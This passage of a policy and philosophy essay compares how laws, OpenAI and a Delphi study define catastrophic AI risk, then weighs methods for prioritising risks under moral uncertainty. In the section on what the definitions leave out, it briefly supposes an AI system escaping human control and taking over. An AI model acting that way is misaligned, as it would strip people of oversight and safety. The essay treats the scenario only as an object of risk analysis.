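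Both states exclude falls in share value from property damage. If an AI system caused a stock market crash that wiped out $5 trillion, none of the lost share value would count towards the legal threshold. In the Delphi study, an economic loss of that size would be catastrophic.

### OpenAI's "severe harm"

AI companies set their own criteria for when a model needs stronger safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, aims to prevent "severe harm". OpenAI defines this as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

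Both of these thresholds are much higher than California's. A disaster that killed 500 people would be ten times the size California requires for a catastrophic risk, but OpenAI would not count it as severe harm unless it also did enormous economic damage or gravely injured many more people. OpenAI's definition is wider than California's in other ways, because it includes economic damage of any kind and does not require the harm to come from a single incident.

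### The money beside each death

Dividing the money threshold in each definition by its threshold for people harmed gives an implied exchange rate. The calculation is simplest for California, where $1 billion divided by 50 people is $20 million per person.

| Definition | People | Money | Implied amount per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study, catastrophic | 1 million killed | $100 billion | $100,000 |
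| RAISE Act before the amendments | 100 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | $10 million |
| SB 53, and the RAISE Act as amended | 50 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI, severe harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Roughly $100 million |

OpenAI's figure is right only if "thousands" and "hundreds of billions" stand for the same multiple, such as 2,000 people and $200 billion. If the words mean 9,000 people and $100 billion, the rate is about $11 million per person. If they mean 1,000 people and $900 billion, it is $900 million.

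Governments have an official figure for the value of preventing one death, called the *value of a statistical life*. The US Department of Transportation used $13.2 million for 2023. The figure is based on how much people will pay, or give up in wages, to slightly reduce their own risk of dying, not on what officials think a particular person is worth. If 100,000 people would each pay $132 to lower their risk by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $13.2 million to prevent one expected death. The department uses the figure to decide, for example, whether a safer road junction is worth building.

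The rate in SB 53 is about one and a half times the official value, and the rate in the original RAISE Act was about three quarters of it. OpenAI's central figure is seven to eight times the official value. A higher rate makes a definition relatively more sensitive to deaths than to money, because a financial loss must be larger to qualify.

The Delphi study's rate is less than a hundredth of the official American value. To match that value, the researchers would have had to set the threshold for deaths at about 7,600 instead of a million, or the financial threshold at $13.2 trillion instead of $100 billion. A worldwide average would be lower, because people in poorer countries can't pay as much for safety, but even a tenth of the American figure is 13 times the study's rate.

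SB 53 counts a serious injury the same as a death, while the Department of Transportation values preventing a serious injury at about a tenth as much as preventing a death. By the department's method, preventing 51 deaths would be worth about $670 million, and preventing 51 serious injuries about $70 million. Either 51 deaths or 51 serious injuries would pass SB 53's threshold, which otherwise requires more than $1 billion of damage.

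The official value of $13.2 million per life is a poor guide to catastrophes. It reflects how people treat small risks to themselves while society carries on as normal. It leaves out what else is lost when most of a country's doctors or engineers die at once, and it gives no value to people who would have lived later. Multiplying it by eight billion people gives about $106,000 trillion. That is many times more money than exists, so nobody could pay it, and the total is not much use for judging how bad extinction would be.

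### Why a threshold is not an exchange rate

A law can list two harms together because each is serious enough to warrant attention, without treating them as equally bad. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that California's legislators value a life at $20 million. Similarly, travellers may have to declare more than $10,000 in cash or more than a litre of spirits on the same customs form because either amount is enough to interest a customs officer, even though they differ in value.

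The structure of SB 53 shows that legislators didn't mean to trade lives against money at $20 million each. At that rate, an incident that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would total $1.7 billion, well above the law's monetary threshold. The incident still wouldn't qualify, because it falls short of both the death and damage thresholds and the law doesn't add the two kinds of harm together.

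The history of the rates also suggests that nobody chose them as prices. When New York halved its casualty threshold, the implied rate doubled from $10 million to $20 million, but the amendments were meant to align the law with California's. In the Delphi study, the researchers first set the financial threshold for catastrophe at $10 billion. Early testers thought this too low, since some estimates already put the annual cost of cybercrime above it, so the researchers raised it to $100 billion. This increased the implied rate per death from $10,000 to $100,000 for reasons unrelated to the value of life. The change also left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion does not fit any level.

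The survey's rubric doesn't give a true exchange rate between deaths and money, because the dollar amount per death changes from one level to the next. The bottom of the "substantial" level equates one death with $1 million. The top of the "severe" level equates a million deaths with $10 billion, or $10,000 per death.

This defence works better for the laws than for the survey. A company in California has to plan for every risk above the threshold, but the law doesn't require it to treat those risks as equally bad. The Delphi study gives each level a number and averages the numbers, so a 1% chance of losing $100 billion adds as much to a risk's score as a 1% chance of extinction. The researchers did not intend the two as equivalents, but anyone who uses the average to set priorities will treat them that way.

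### What the definitions leave out

A threshold determines which risks people must consider, even if it doesn't set a price on harm. Developers in California must assess the risk of an unsupervised cyberattack causing $1.1 billion in property damage, but they don't have to assess one that could kill 45 people and do little other damage. The differences are much greater for harms that aren't measured in casualties or money.

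| Scenario | Delphi rubric | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | OpenAI's severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, extinction | Catastrophic | Covered, if it comes from a single incident of a listed kind | Covered |
| O, oppression | Catastrophic, as authoritarian lock-in | Not covered | Covered only if taking or keeping power does enough other damage |
| S, suffering | No suitable area of harm | Not covered | Not covered |
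| D, diffuse harm | Unclear | Not covered | Possibly covered, as economic damage |

The laws exclude *oppression* more thoroughly than their thresholds suggest. In Forethought's coup scenario, even if the head of state's military robots killed thousands of people, the incident would probably not fit the definition, because the robots would be acting under human supervision, nobody would have lost control of them, and they might use only conventional weapons. Both laws also exclude risks from lawful federal government activity, which could cover much of what a president does before openly breaking the law.

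A takeover by an AI system that had escaped human control would fit the law's definition if it killed more than 50 people. The dictatorship that followed would not count toward the definition, even if it lasted a million years.

*Diffuse harm* fails both the requirement of a single incident and the requirement of casualties or property damage. It is more likely to meet OpenAI's definition. If a 1% loss of skill and understanding reduced the world's economic output by 1%, the damage would exceed $1 trillion a year. That loss would qualify, but people's confusion would count only to the extent that it reduced output. OpenAI's 2025 framework also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of dangerous capability and left it to the company's other policies, although persuasion is one of the likelier ways for AI to mislead billions of people slightly.

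There are reasonable arguments for narrow definitions. A court can count deaths and estimate the cost of a destroyed power station, but would struggle to decide whether a company had contributed to a 1% decline in public understanding. Other laws deal with privacy, discrimination and elections. A legislature may also prefer to start with harms that almost everyone agrees are terrible.

These arguments justify leaving some harms out of a particular law, but they do not show that those harms are smaller. The danger is that a legal category becomes the usual meaning of "catastrophic AI risk", and companies then build their safety work around it. California's definition may last a long time. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review several definitions every year, including that of a frontier model but not that of catastrophic risk. New York leaves more room to reconsider.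 The text published by the State Senate requires the responsible office to include any recommended updates to the law in an annual report from 2028.

### Using only the order of the levels

In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) propose a method that needs only the order of the severity levels, not an exact score for each. They argue that precise scores for AI harms are often arbitrary. For instance, curators of an AI incident database have given different severity ratings to the same event.

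Vei and colleagues use a public collection of incidents in which people have labelled the harms. They adapt the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, to measure how concentrated each type of harm is at particular levels of severity. Political and physical harms were the most concentrated, and they conclude that these need the most urgent attention. They report that the ranking of harms stayed stable when they changed the order of severity or added errors to the labels.

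This removes the need to decide that a million deaths are as bad as a loss of $100 billion, at least if the labellers can agree on an order. But ranking types of harm still means reducing many incidents at different levels to a single number. Vei and colleagues say that, with purely ordered data, their measure and an older index based on average ranks are linear transformations of each other. An average of ranks treats neighbouring ranks as equally far apart, much as the Delphi study's average does with its five levels. The method therefore seems to avoid arbitrary scores for single incidents, but not entirely for the totals. Records of past incidents also can't include extinction or permanent oppression, because neither has happened.

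If we use only the order of the severity levels, the Delphi results can't settle whether dangerous capabilities or false information is the more severe risk. On order alone, one risk is clearly more severe than another only if it is at least as likely to reach every level and more likely to reach at least one. Dangerous capabilities are 8.7 percentage points more likely than false information to reach the top level, catastrophic. With equal steps between levels, a risk's average severity is 1 plus its chances of reaching each of levels 2, 3, 4 and 5. The two averages differ by only about 0.05, but the top level alone contributes a difference of 0.087, so false information must be more likely to reach at least one of the lower levels.

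## Setting priorities without a complete ranking

A foundation with money to spend on AI risk has to choose a project, even if its board can't agree on how bad each catastrophe would be. Philosophers have proposed several methods for making that choice, but the methods lead to different projects when a board applies them to scenarios E, O, S and D.

### The four scenarios on three moral views

Suppose the board takes three moral views seriously. On the *total view*, everyone who ever lives counts. On the *asymmetric view*, losses to people alive now count, and so do future lives that are not worth living, but it is no loss if happy people are never born. On the *suffering-only view*, only suffering matters. The table shows how many good life-years each scenario loses on each view.

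| Scenario | Total view | Asymmetric view | Suffering-only view |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, extinction | 8,000 trillion | 320 billion | 0 |
| O, oppression | 2,400 trillion | 96 billion | 2,400 trillion |
| S, suffering | 100 trillion | 100 trillion | 100 trillion |
| D, diffuse harm | 3.2 billion | 3.2 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Order, worst first | E, O, S, D | S, E, O, D | O, S, D, E |

Scenario O loses only 96 billion on the asymmetric view because only people alive at the start count as worse off. The last column treats everything people lose in O and D as suffering, which probably exaggerates the suffering in O, since much of what a dictatorship takes away is freedom. If less than one twenty-fourth of the loss in O were suffering, S would be worse than O.

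All three views put O and S above D. They differ most about extinction, which is the worst outcome on the total view and the least bad on the suffering-only view.

### What a budget can change

Suppose the foundation's budget could lower the chance of D by 10 percentage points, or the chance of any one of the others by 0.001 points. The gain from each project, in millions of good life-years, is the loss from that catastrophe multiplied by the reduction in its probability.

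| Project | Total view | Asymmetric view | Suffering-only view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent E | 80,000 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Prevent O | 24,000 | 0.96 | 24,000 |
| Prevent S | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Prevent D | 320 | 320 | 320 |

These figures assume that digital minds can suffer. If the chance that they can is only 32%, the expected gain from preventing S falls to 320 million, the same as for D. Below 32%, preventing D is the best project on the asymmetric view. D is the least bad outcome on that view, but the budget changes its probability 10,000 times as much. On the other two views, preventing O still achieves 75 times as much as preventing D.

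### Discarding projects that are worse on every view

The board can start by discarding any project that is worse than some other project on every view it finds acceptable. Preventing S does about three times as much good as preventing D on all three views, so the board discards the D project. If it thought there was only a 10% chance that digital minds can suffer, the S project would gain 100 million and the board would discard that one instead. Members can take this step without agreeing about morality, but they need to roughly agree on the probability. If they could defend any figure from 10% to 90%, they would have to keep both projects.

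This method usually leaves several options. Herlitz (2023), in *Toward a Hybrid Theory of How to Allocate Health-related Resources*, explains why difficult comparisons are so common in health care. A government can divide its health budget in countless ways, many of them obviously poor. Once it has ruled those out, the rest tend to be good in different ways, so the hard comparisons are mostly among the best options. Ruling out the worse options still prevents waste, because nobody on the board has a reason to fund a project when another does more good on every view.

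One might also object that the step could discard every project. Herlitz (2020), in *Nondeterminacy, cycles and rational choice*, argues that incomplete rankings can produce cycles in which every option is worse than another. The board can't face such a cycle if each view ranks all the projects consistently. If project A is worse than B on every view, and B is worse than C on every view, then A is worse than C on every view, so C can't also be worse than A.

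Compromise projects are harder to handle. Suppose project C would gain 20 billion good life-years on the total view, 900 million on the asymmetric view and 20 billion on the suffering-only view. No project beats C on all three views, but on each view some project beats it. Herlitz's *Nondeterminacy and Reasonable Choice* formulates a general rule that would exclude C, because every acceptable way of making the ranking precise puts some project above it. The board could keep C by also accepting mixtures of the views as ways of making the ranking precise. For example, C is the best project for someone who is 99% confident in the asymmetric view and divides the other 1% equally between the other two.

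### Choosing any project that remains

The economist Amartya Sen calls an option *maximal* if no alternative is better, and would allow people to choose any such option. Under this rule, without C, the board could fund work on E, O or S.

Herlitz thinks this is too permissive. If two projects are equally good, that fully justifies choosing either, but the justification is weaker if nobody can rank them. Chang similarly argues that picking one arbitrarily leaves open how to resolve the conflict. Herlitz adds that when a decision affects many people, they need to see it as legitimate, and it isn't very persuasive to tell patients only that the treatment someone else received was not worse than theirs.

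Sen's rule is easier to defend for one grant than for many. A board that must spend its money by December can truthfully say that no other project was better on every view. But if it makes many grants this way, choices that are each maximal can still add up to a poor result.

### Combining the views by expected value

Instead of choosing arbitrarily, the board could weight each view by how likely it is to be correct. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, argue that people should do this whenever it is possible. Choice-worthiness is the strength of the case for an option on a given moral theory, and its expected value is

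(confidence in view 1 × gain on view 1) + (confidence in view 2 × gain on view 2) + …

Suppose the board is 60% confident in the asymmetric view and 20% confident in each of the others. Preventing E has an expected gain of about 16 billion good life-years, compared with 9.6 billion for O, 1 billion for S and 0.32 billion for D. A rival approach, My Favourite Theory, is to follow the theory that seems most plausible, which here means preventing S. MacAskill and Ord reject that approach. The other two views would have no influence on the decision, even though the board has a combined 40% confidence in them.

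But the calculation puts extinction first even though 80% of the board's confidence is in views that rank preventing E as the worst or second-worst project. If the board considered only the asymmetric and total views, 1.25% confidence in the total view would be enough to put E ahead of S. If humanity could otherwise last a billion years instead of a million, confidence of one in 80,000 would be enough. In *Democratising Risk*, a critique of existential risk research, Cremer and Kemp (2021) point out that such methods tend to let total utilitarianism outweigh other theories once people assume large future populations.

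One reply is that this is how expected value should work. We take precautions against unlikely disasters because so much is at stake, and future people may matter as much as the total view implies. Anyone who wants to ignore unlikely theories has to set a probability threshold for doing so. These replies are reasonable at 20% confidence, but much less so at one in 80,000, which the board could hardly tell from zero.

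The calculation also needs a common unit. The total and asymmetric views can share one, because on both, taking a good year from someone alive now is a loss of 1. It's less clear how to put the suffering-only view on the same scale. The table assumes that a given amount of suffering is equally bad on all three views. If suffering mattered ten times as much on the suffering-only view, the expected gain from preventing O would rise to about 53 billion, and O would come first.

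### Testing a range of weights

A board that distrusts exact weights can vary them and see when the best project changes. With the common unit in the table, the choice between E and O depends only on how the board divides its confidence between the total view and the suffering-only view. E ranks above O if the total view gets more than 30% of the confidence placed in those two views. Preventing S is best only if the board is about 96% confident in the asymmetric view and no more than about 1.25% confident in the total view.

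The board therefore doesn't need to settle every disagreement. A member who puts the asymmetric view at 30% and one who puts it at 80% can make the same choice between E and O, as long as they agree about the other two views.

The difficulty is deciding which range of weights to test. If every weight from 0% to 100% is acceptable, the test can't settle the choice between E, O and S. A narrow range gives a clear answer, but whoever chose it may have determined the result. The most useful thing to report is the weight at which the answer changes, so that readers can judge whether their own weight is above or below it.

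### Giving each view an equal stake

Normalising rescales the views so that the same amount is at stake on each, which avoids the need for a common unit. The website *Moral Uncertainty Tool* (2021), which draws on MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), lists four ways to do this. The board could equalise the gap between the best and worst options, the best and the average, or the worst and the average. It could also equalise the variance, a measure of how widely the values spread around their average.

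If the board equalises the gap between the best and worst projects on each view, the best scores 1 and the worst 0, so the enormous numbers on the total view no longer decide the result. With the same confidence as before, preventing S scores 0.61, O 0.26, E 0.20 and D 0.19. Equalising the variance also puts S first.

But the result can depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose someone proposes a careless project that would *raise* the chance of S by 0.1 percentage points, a loss of 100 billion good life-years on every view. The board rejects it, but having it on the list widens the gap between the best and worst options. On the asymmetric view, the differences among the original projects almost disappear. Preventing E now scores 0.96 and preventing S scores 0.88, so the rejected project has changed which of the original projects comes first. The board could avoid this by measuring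 the gap across everything it might ever do, but it would then have to decide which options to include.

Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that following My Favourite Theory can lead to a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory the person finds at all plausible. He argues that variance normalisation and several other methods that avoid comparing value between theories have the same problem.

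Normalising each decision separately can leave a board worse off on every view it holds. Suppose a board has equal confidence in three views and makes three decisions. In each decision, one option gains 1 on two views and loses 10 on the third, and the loss falls on a different view each time. If the board normalises each decision separately, each gain of 1 counts as much as the loss of 10, so it accepts all three options. The total on each view is then 1 + 1 − 10 = −8. Normalising the three decisions together would prevent this, but only if the board knew in advance what it would have to decide.

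### A moral parliament

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, suggest imagining a parliament whose delegates represent different moral theories. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to the decision-maker's confidence in it, and the right choice is whatever the parliament would decide. They favour *proportional chances voting*, in which an option with 60% of the votes has a 60% chance of winning.

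Under majority rule, delegates for the asymmetric view could win every vote in the board's parliament. When votes buy chances instead, delegates for the other views always have something to trade. Suppose half the delegates represent the total view and half the asymmetric view, and they have two decisions to make:

1. Whether to fund the E project or the S project from the table.
2. Whether to fund an E project a quarter as effective as the one in the table, or an S project ten times as effective.

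Without a deal, each side has an even chance of winning each vote. Delegates for the total view care more about the first decision, and delegates for the asymmetric view care more about the second, so they can agree to fund the E project in the first and the large S project in the second. This deal raises the expected gain from 55.5 billion good life-years to 90 billion by the total view's standards, and from 5.5 billion to 10 billion by the asymmetric view's.

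A real board would have to predict what imaginary delegates would agree to, and different bargaining rules can lead to different agreements. The outcome also depends on which decisions the parliament considers together. If delegates can't reach a deal, leaving a single large grant to chance may seem irresponsible. Luck would matter much less over a hundred equal grants. If delegates always voted for their own best project, about 60 of those grants would go to S and 20 each to E and O.

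### Splitting the budget

The board could get a similar result without a lottery by assigning each worldview a share of the money and spending that share on the project that is best on that view. If 60% went to S and 20% each to E and O, and gains were proportional to spending, the foundation would achieve 60% of the best possible gain on the asymmetric view, 27% on the total view and 23% on the suffering-only view. Spending everything on E would achieve almost nothing on the asymmetric view and nothing on the suffering-only view.

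One objection to splitting the budget is that it wastes money. If gains are proportional to spending, then for any fixed weights and common unit, putting the whole budget into the best project does at least as well as any split. With the weights used earlier, the split has an expected gain of 5.7 billion good life-years, about a third of the expected gain from spending everything on E.

In practice, gains are rarely proportional to spending. A field with five good research groups may not be able to use ten times as much money well, so a large foundation could have reason to fund several projects even if it were certain about morality. A small donor is less likely to run out of good opportunities. Splitting the budget also limits the damage if the board has chosen a bad common unit. The board still has to choose the shares, though, and fixed shares can rule out useful trades like the one in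 the parliament.

### When permissible choices add up to a loss

The value leakage described earlier happened when two hospitals chose independently. A single board can cause the same problem by making several choices in a row.

Suppose the board can fund either the E project or O+, an improved version of the O project that reduces the chance of dictatorship by a tenth more for the same money. Neither is better on all three views, so under Sen's rule the board may choose E. Before it pays, it can switch to the ordinary O project. E and O are also unranked, so the board may switch. If it does, it ends up with O when it could have had O+, which is better on every view.

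Someone might then offer the board O+ in exchange for O and a fee, which the board has good reason to pay. If the same offers were repeated, the board could spend its whole budget on fees and never fund any research. Philosophers call this a *money pump*. Herlitz describes this one as weak because Sen's rule allows the losing choices but does not require them.

Herlitz mentions two existing solutions. Edward McClennen proposes being *resolute*, which means making a plan and keeping to it. Rabinowicz proposes being *sophisticated*, which means predicting one's later choices and taking them into account now. A sophisticated board that expected to abandon E for O would choose O+ at the start. To be resolute, a board needs a reason to keep to its plan after its members have changed their minds or left. Being sophisticated requires knowing which projects the board will be able to fund later, and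 AI research changes so fast that few funders will know this even a year ahead.

A third approach is to add a tie-breaker, but that can make preferences circular. In Herlitz's example, someone choosing wine finds a Chablis more enjoyable than a Pinot Grigio but cannot rank either against a Bordeaux. When enjoyment doesn't settle the choice, they pick the more environmentally friendly wine. The Pinot Grigio is the most environmentally friendly and the Chablis the least. They prefer the Bordeaux to the Chablis, the Pinot Grigio to the Bordeaux, and the Chablis to the Pinot Grigio, so whichever wine they choose, they prefer another.

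The buyer could break the cycle by discarding the Pinot Grigio first, since the Chablis is more enjoyable. The Bordeaux then wins on the tie-breaker. But if the shop runs out of Chablis, nothing rules out the Pinot Grigio, and it beats the Bordeaux on the tie-breaker. The buyer switches wines because a wine they weren't going to buy has sold out. Herlitz (2019), in *Nondeterminacy, Two-Step Models, and Justified Choice*, argues that methods with a secondary criterion risk this kind of inconsistency unless they allow only certain criteria.

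A foundation could make the same mistake if it chose between unranked projects by the size of the recipient organisation. Its decision to fund work on extinction might then depend on whether a third project was still available, even though it was never going to fund that project.

### Committing to a priority

In 2018, Herlitz proposed discarding the worse options and then using caps on values to choose among the rest. In his 2023 version, a society can make that choice through a broader commitment, for example to solidarity with its weakest members. Chang argues that a commitment can create a reason, and Herlitz extends this idea to whole societies. A society committed to solidarity still can't choose a discarded option, meaning one that is worse than another on its shared values, such as improving health and meeting the greatest needs.

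The simplest safe commitment for the foundation is to adopt one acceptable view and rank every remaining project by it. If the board commits to the suffering-only view, it chooses O+ and has no reason to exchange it for O. If it commits to the total view, it chooses E and keeps it. Each view ranks all the projects consistently, so neither commitment can produce a cycle like the one with the wines.

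But in that case, the board has picked a single scale after all. Herlitz warns that applying such a scale repeatedly, as though it were correct, can build an injustice into the system, with the same group losing every time. A board that always used the total view might never fund work for digital minds, since preventing E or O gains far more on that view. A commitment makes this choice visible, but it doesn't make the neglect fair. The commitment also has to last, because a board that committed to the total view in January and the suffering-only view in June could still choose E over O+ and then exchange E for O.

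### Who should set the weights

A private donor can commit their own money to whatever they like, but AI catastrophes would affect everyone. Herlitz says it would be dictatorial for one person to create a reason for a whole society by making a commitment on its behalf. He wants people to commit knowingly to particular values through fair democratic procedures. Ordinary elections are too general for this, so he calls for a public debate about what the commitments should be.

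The bioethicist Nir Eyal doubts that public deliberation can solve this problem. *Incommensurability and democratic deliberation in bioethics* (Eyal, 2024) rejects the argument that health policy should use deliberation because it can settle choices between incommensurable policies and make the result legitimate. *The Scaleup Costs, Size, and Statistics Challenge to Democratic Deliberation* (Eyal, 2026) examines citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected people hear evidence, discuss it and vote. These assemblies are expensive, so they have to be small, which makes them unreliable evidence of what the public would want. France's assembly on climate change cost over €6 million, more than €40,000 for each of its 150 members.

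A random sample of 150 has a margin of error of about eight percentage points on a yes-or-no question, so it can reliably detect a majority of 70% but not one of 55%. People most often recommend deliberation for closely divided questions. In British Columbia, an assembly deliberated for 11 months and proposed a new voting system, which then failed in a referendum.

Someone could reply that the assembly's job is to decide, not to measure opinion, and that we accept the verdicts of criminal juries, which are even smaller. Eyal answers that juries may have this authority because the public has agreed to accept their decisions, and that the public could equally agree to accept a coin toss. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks deliberation is legitimate in itself. But a new coin toss for each grant could lead a foundation from O+ to E and then to O, whereas an assembly could choose one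 set of weights and explain why it should apply to all later grants.

Eyal also asks whether lawyers, elected representatives or a demonstrably impartial AI system could find compromises faster. To use an AI system to set priorities among AI risks, people would have to trust it before they had dealt with some of those risks. Eyal's work is about health policy, though he suspects the same problems apply elsewhere.

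No procedure can include everyone with something at stake. Saunders (2026) points out in *How Bioethicists Can Contribute to Democratic Deliberation* that referendums, assemblies and elections leave out children and future generations, and suggests that bioethicists could object on their behalf. On the total view, people not yet born bear almost all of the loss in scenario E, and digital minds bear all of it in S. But giving them representatives would not be neutral, because a delegate voting on behalf of people who might never be born would be assuming that their absence is a loss, which supporters of the asymmetric view deny.

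Cremer and Kemp want democratic control over the study of existential risk and the policies based on it. They argue that the field's most influential work relies on total utilitarianism, the moral priority of the far future and the hope of improving human beings through technology, a combination of views that few people share. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, which includes utilitarianism. They recommend citizens' assemblies, surveys and a more diverse group of researchers, and think policies that would expose ordinary citizens to risk should require those citizens' approval.

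Their strongest argument is that the remedies can themselves be dangerous. Governments often use emergencies to take powers that they later keep, and they could use the threat of extinction to justify almost anything. Bostrom has discussed worldwide surveillance as a defence against technologies that could destroy civilisation. Suppose such a system lowered the chance of scenario E by 0.001 percentage points. If it raised the chance of scenario O by more than about 0.0033 points, it would do more harm than good on both the total and asymmetric views. On the suffering-only view, any increase would be too much. People who would live under the surveillance have good reason to want a say in whether to accept that risk.

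Cremer and Kemp also argue that diverse groups make better judgements than small groups of experts. Eyal disputes this, because people who are new to a subject may repeat the first confident opinions they hear, and a few days of discussion leaves little time to question them. Experts may disagree more usefully after years of criticising each other's work. This is a better argument for letting experts estimate probabilities than for letting them choose moral weights. Experience in computer security may help someone estimate the chance of a takeover, but it doesn't show how much freedom is worth compared with survival.

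Setting priorities requires some judgment now about what makes a future bad. The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed that humanity should first make itself safe and then take time to reflect on what kind of future it wants. Cremer and Kemp object that we can't know which futures to guard against without that judgment. They propose studying how likely catastrophes are separately from how bad they would be. A foundation could do this by publishing its probabilities and moral weights in separate tables, so that anyone who rejected the weights could replace them and recalculate the priorities.
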